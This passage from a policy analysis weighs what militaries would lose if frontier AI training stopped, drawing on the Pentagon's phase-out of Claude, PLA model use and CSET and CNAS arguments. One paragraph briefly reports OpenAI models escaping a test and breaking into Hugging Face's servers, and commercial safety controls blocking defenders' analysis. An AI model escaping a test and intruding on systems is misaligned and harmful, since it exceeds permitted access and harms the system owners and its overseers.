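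If only Chinese laboratories stopped frontier training, the PLA could switch to American open-weight models. The best of these trails the frontier by 177 days, 84 days more than the best Chinese one. PLA researchers have built on American weights before, as with ChatBIT. The extra 84 days would make little difference for translating documents or drafting letters.

For years, American defense officials have rejected the idea of holding back on AI. In May 2023, the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, opposed "taking a knee for six months" (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). In September 2026, Graham reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer had answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach."

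A state that stops training frontier models keeps the ones it already has, so comparing this to disarmament is misleading for office work. A six-month pause is also shorter than the 203 days the Pentagon took to put ChatGPT on its portal. The comparison is fairer for hacking, because a rival could use its newer models directly against the state that had stopped. That is a reason not to stop alone, but a state could still agree to stop together with its rivals.

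### If every state stops

If all states stopped frontier training, public models would stay at roughly their present level. Armed forces could still get more out of them by fine-tuning them on internal documents, improving retrieval, writing clearer instructions, or connecting them to solvers and databases. Earlier experiments found sizable gains from each of these. Unless the agreement also limited chips, cheaper hardware would let field units run models that now need a server room.

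If such work raised the value of today's public model from 90 to 93 for translation and from 30 to 40 for network attacks, the loss in the example would fall from 18 points to 13.6. This estimate is generous, because better tools would also have improved the frontier model that nobody trained.

The 18 points also overstate the military loss, because no rival would have the better model either. How much this matters depends on whether the two sides' models work against each other, as they do in hacking. If nobody's attack tools improve, a state loses some ability to attack but also faces weaker attacks. Translation is different, because a Chinese model that translates English perfectly does not make an American model's Chinese worse. Both sides would keep spending the staff hours that a better model might have saved.

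A joint stop would leave states with closed frontier models ahead of those without them. In the example, today's frontier model is worth 94 for translation and 45 for network attacks, so a state with only public models would stay 6.2 points behind one that kept its closed models. Countries without frontier laboratories would have good reason to ask for access to those models before agreeing to a stop.

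The other difficulty is that a state could secretly keep training and gain the full benefit while everyone else stopped. The temptation is weak for staff work, because slightly better memoranda aren't worth the risk of exposure. It is stronger for tasks where better models keep adding value, and an agreement would need enough inspection to counter it.

### The replacement of Claude

According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), Claude was the only language model on the American military's classified systems in February 2026, and it ran there through a partnership with the software company Palantir. Three rivals were available only on unclassified systems. During its operations against Iran, the military relied heavily on Claude in Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting.

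A dispute over Anthropic's contract terms led the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that President Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude. Because the reason was unrelated to how well Claude worked, the phase-out resembles an experiment that removes a tool to measure the effect on the work.

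Early reports say that losing Claude hurt the Pentagon's work. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters article from March, cites an official who said that staff were in some cases querying large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, a job Claude had done before. Developers lost Claude Code, which they had widely used to write software, and faced losing agents they had built to sift through data. Some staff deliberately delayed the change. One contractor called Claude the best model and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Executive Gov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* also cites sources who doubted that Grok was an equal substitute.

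The people who complained had chosen Claude and built their work around it, so they were likely to dislike any replacement. Joe Saunders, the head of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The change was faster. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by September 10, and Maven had moved months earlier, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

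The Pentagon took weeks longer than planned to stop using Anthropic's products. It had intended to finish by the end of August but needed more time because Claude was part of so many systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of BBC reporting. The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using the products. The department had to move its intelligence analysis in Maven to other models, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a report by the BBC's Spanish service in Prensa Libre.

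#### What took Claude's place

On May 1, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The companies are OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI, according to Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms*, which summarizes the Wall Street Journal. Several of them publish open-weight models and also sell closed products, and Reflection AI set out to build open models. The Pentagon may therefore have open-weight models on its classified networks, but neither article lists the models it received.

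Published descriptions of the work mention ChatGPT and Grok. Michael told reporters that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so he had a strong incentive to call the change a success.

*Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg article published in The Star, describes the Pentagon's comparison of models from OpenAI, Google and others. The tests began in March on a platform separate from Maven and involved 25 "power users" in five military commands around the world. The models responded differently to the same prompts, and users got better results when they adjusted the wording for each model. A senior official said there had been less resistance to the alternatives than expected and that the Pentagon might publish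 the final evaluation, but gave no scores or rankings.

The Pentagon could have learned quite a lot from 25 people by having them do the same tasks with each model, without knowing which one they were using, and comparing their times and errors. A count of complaints is a much weaker measure, because users who know that the decision has already been made by order have little reason to object. One official told Reuters that staff complied because nobody wanted to end a career over it.

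#### What the case can show

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining people who have learned to rely on the old one takes much longer. Most of the early damage in the Pentagon came from this slower adjustment. Staff had to rebuild prompts, workflows and agents, and would have had to even if the new model had been better in every way.

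A country that stopped frontier training would not face the disruption of switching models at once, because its staff could keep the models they already used. The disruption would come later if they moved from a domestic closed model to a foreign open one. An office can limit it by keeping its prompts and templates separate from any one model and testing them on a second model in advance.

The case is weaker evidence about capability. The Pentagon replaced one American frontier model with others of about the same level, so nobody had to work with a clearly older one. Michael's comparison also involved newer versions of ChatGPT, while the Claude in Maven may have been an older version. If users really did notice a large improvement, that suggests the value of newer models for intelligence analysis had not leveled off by 2026. Without scores, there is no way to tell whether the improvement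 came from greater capability or from a difference in speed, style or software.

The courts could still reverse the Pentagon's move away from Claude. A federal judge ruled against the Pentagon in August, but an appeals court upheld its blacklisting of Anthropic in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October, 17 former officials from both political parties asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026). If Claude returned, the Pentagon could compare the models on the same work, but it would have to pay for switching again.

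### Objections to the argument

The many tenders and users don't prove that public models are good enough, because a military can adopt a tool that works badly. The argument has to rest on tests. The test evidence is fairly strong for translation between major languages and very thin for paperwork. Ondrejka adds that planning software fails without obvious signs. A logistics program that works with the wrong constraint may look fine until a crisis, so staff could use it happily for months.

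This objection has limited force because the loss depends on the difference between the two models. If a public model and a frontier model both miss the same constraint, the error lowers *P* and *F* equally and leaves the loss unchanged. Hidden errors increase the loss only where the frontier model would have avoided them. In several of the tests on summaries and planning, the strongest closed models made the same kinds of errors, and some made them about as often.

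The Pentagon's choices seem to count against public models. It has mostly chosen closed models for its staff, and Ondrejka describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that promises national security staff the most capable models "without delay." Vincent quotes Michael's view that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model, since troops would be in a "suboptimal" position if that model had not kept up with the frontier.

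But the Pentagon's preference shows only that it considers *F* larger than *P*, not how much larger. Michael was also relaxed about short delays. When Anthropic released Mythos, which experts considered far ahead of its competitors, he told Bloomberg that rivals would offer similar capabilities in their new releases, which come every month or two. If he can wait that long for a powerful new model, he can probably wait six months for small improvements in routine tasks such as writing meeting minutes.

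An open model is sometimes also more useful than a closed one. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to Ondrejka, the safety controls of commercial AI services blocked Hugging Face's security staff from analyzing the attack. The staff ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead, and AI helped them reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events in hours rather than days. This is a single case, but the work was harder than most military staff paperwork.

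The objection about the choice of tasks is harder to answer, because staff work may be only a small part of what states want from AI. Besides the request for translation and document drafting, McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests for DeepSeek-based systems to control groups of unmanned vehicles and to support "psychological attack" and propaganda. The American military used Claude in a targeting platform during a war. Results on translation and memoranda don't show how quickly the value of these uses is rising. If these uses account for most of AI's value to states, the total loss could be large even if there were no loss in staff work.

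The value of AI in staff work seems to level off partly because people still collect the figures, send drafts around and open the files. A later model might do the whole job as an agent, and that value would then start rising again. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer did the work of four hours on government systems. This twelvefold difference is a personal estimate, but it is far larger than a better draft could explain.

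The official blamed the software more than the models. GenAI.mil didn't let other programs use its models, couldn't access the official's inbox and offered no way to build agents. The Pentagon could add all of these features without training a new model. But today's public models may not be reliable enough to run such long jobs. Within staff work, a freeze would probably hurt the military most on these jobs.

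The last objection is that a rival may keep improving its models. This hardly matters for a single translation, but a whole headquarters competes with its rival on speed. Ondrejka describes the military's goal as seeing, deciding and acting faster than an adversary can respond. If a rival's staff could produce a sound plan in one hour and one's own staff needed six, even slightly better staff work would give the rival a military advantage.

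A rival with a better model would become several times faster only if it let the model act with little review. In the earlier example of a long file, a more accurate model saved the analyst only a few minutes, because checking the summary took as long as before. Cutting review might work if the model were reliable enough, but would otherwise be dangerous. A state that stopped training would be betting that models won't soon be reliable enough for armies to drop most of the checking. The published error rates support this bet for now, but not for many years ahead.

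### Two views of Chinese models

American researchers have mostly asked what the PLA would lose if Chinese progress slowed. McFaul and Bresnick of CSET argue that commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's best models. They infer that slowing China's frontier development through limits on chips would also hamper the PLA, because the PLA uses those models.

The inference is reasonable for tasks whose value keeps rising but weak for staff work, because the PLA has already requested or downloaded models that can translate and draft. Slower progress would leave the PLA with those models and only keep it from getting better ones, and American open-weight models could supply part of the difference. McFaul and Bresnick say that public procurement documents do not support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

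Chip limits could still affect staff work by restricting how many officers can use a model at once, even if the model itself were free and good enough. A downloaded model needs processors to run, and McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. One, from July 2024, was for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia processors. A country that gave up frontier training but kept its chips would not face this limit.

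*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the US government should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. A system that can run a cyber campaign by itself is dangerous even if an American system is better. CNAS warns that policy based on rankings leads to complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. One of its recommendations is that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. When CNAS wrote, the department had published only three, all weeks or months late.

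CNAS is writing about threats, but the same reasoning applies to staff work. If a PLA office can get a usable translation of an American manual from its model, it doesn't matter whether that model is three or nine months behind the frontier. By this standard, slowing China's laboratories now would come too late to deny the PLA routine language work. An American headquarters could likewise check whether a public model meets its own standard before asking whether a better one exists.

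The absolute standard is less useful for judging a state's own models in a direct contest. A defensive model that could stop every attack from last year's models may fail against this year's. For hacking, electronic warfare and the detection of planted reports, a state needs to know both what its models can do and how far they trail the adversary's. CSET's concern about the pace of progress is therefore most relevant to these tasks, while CNAS's standard is the better guide to translation, summaries and paperwork.
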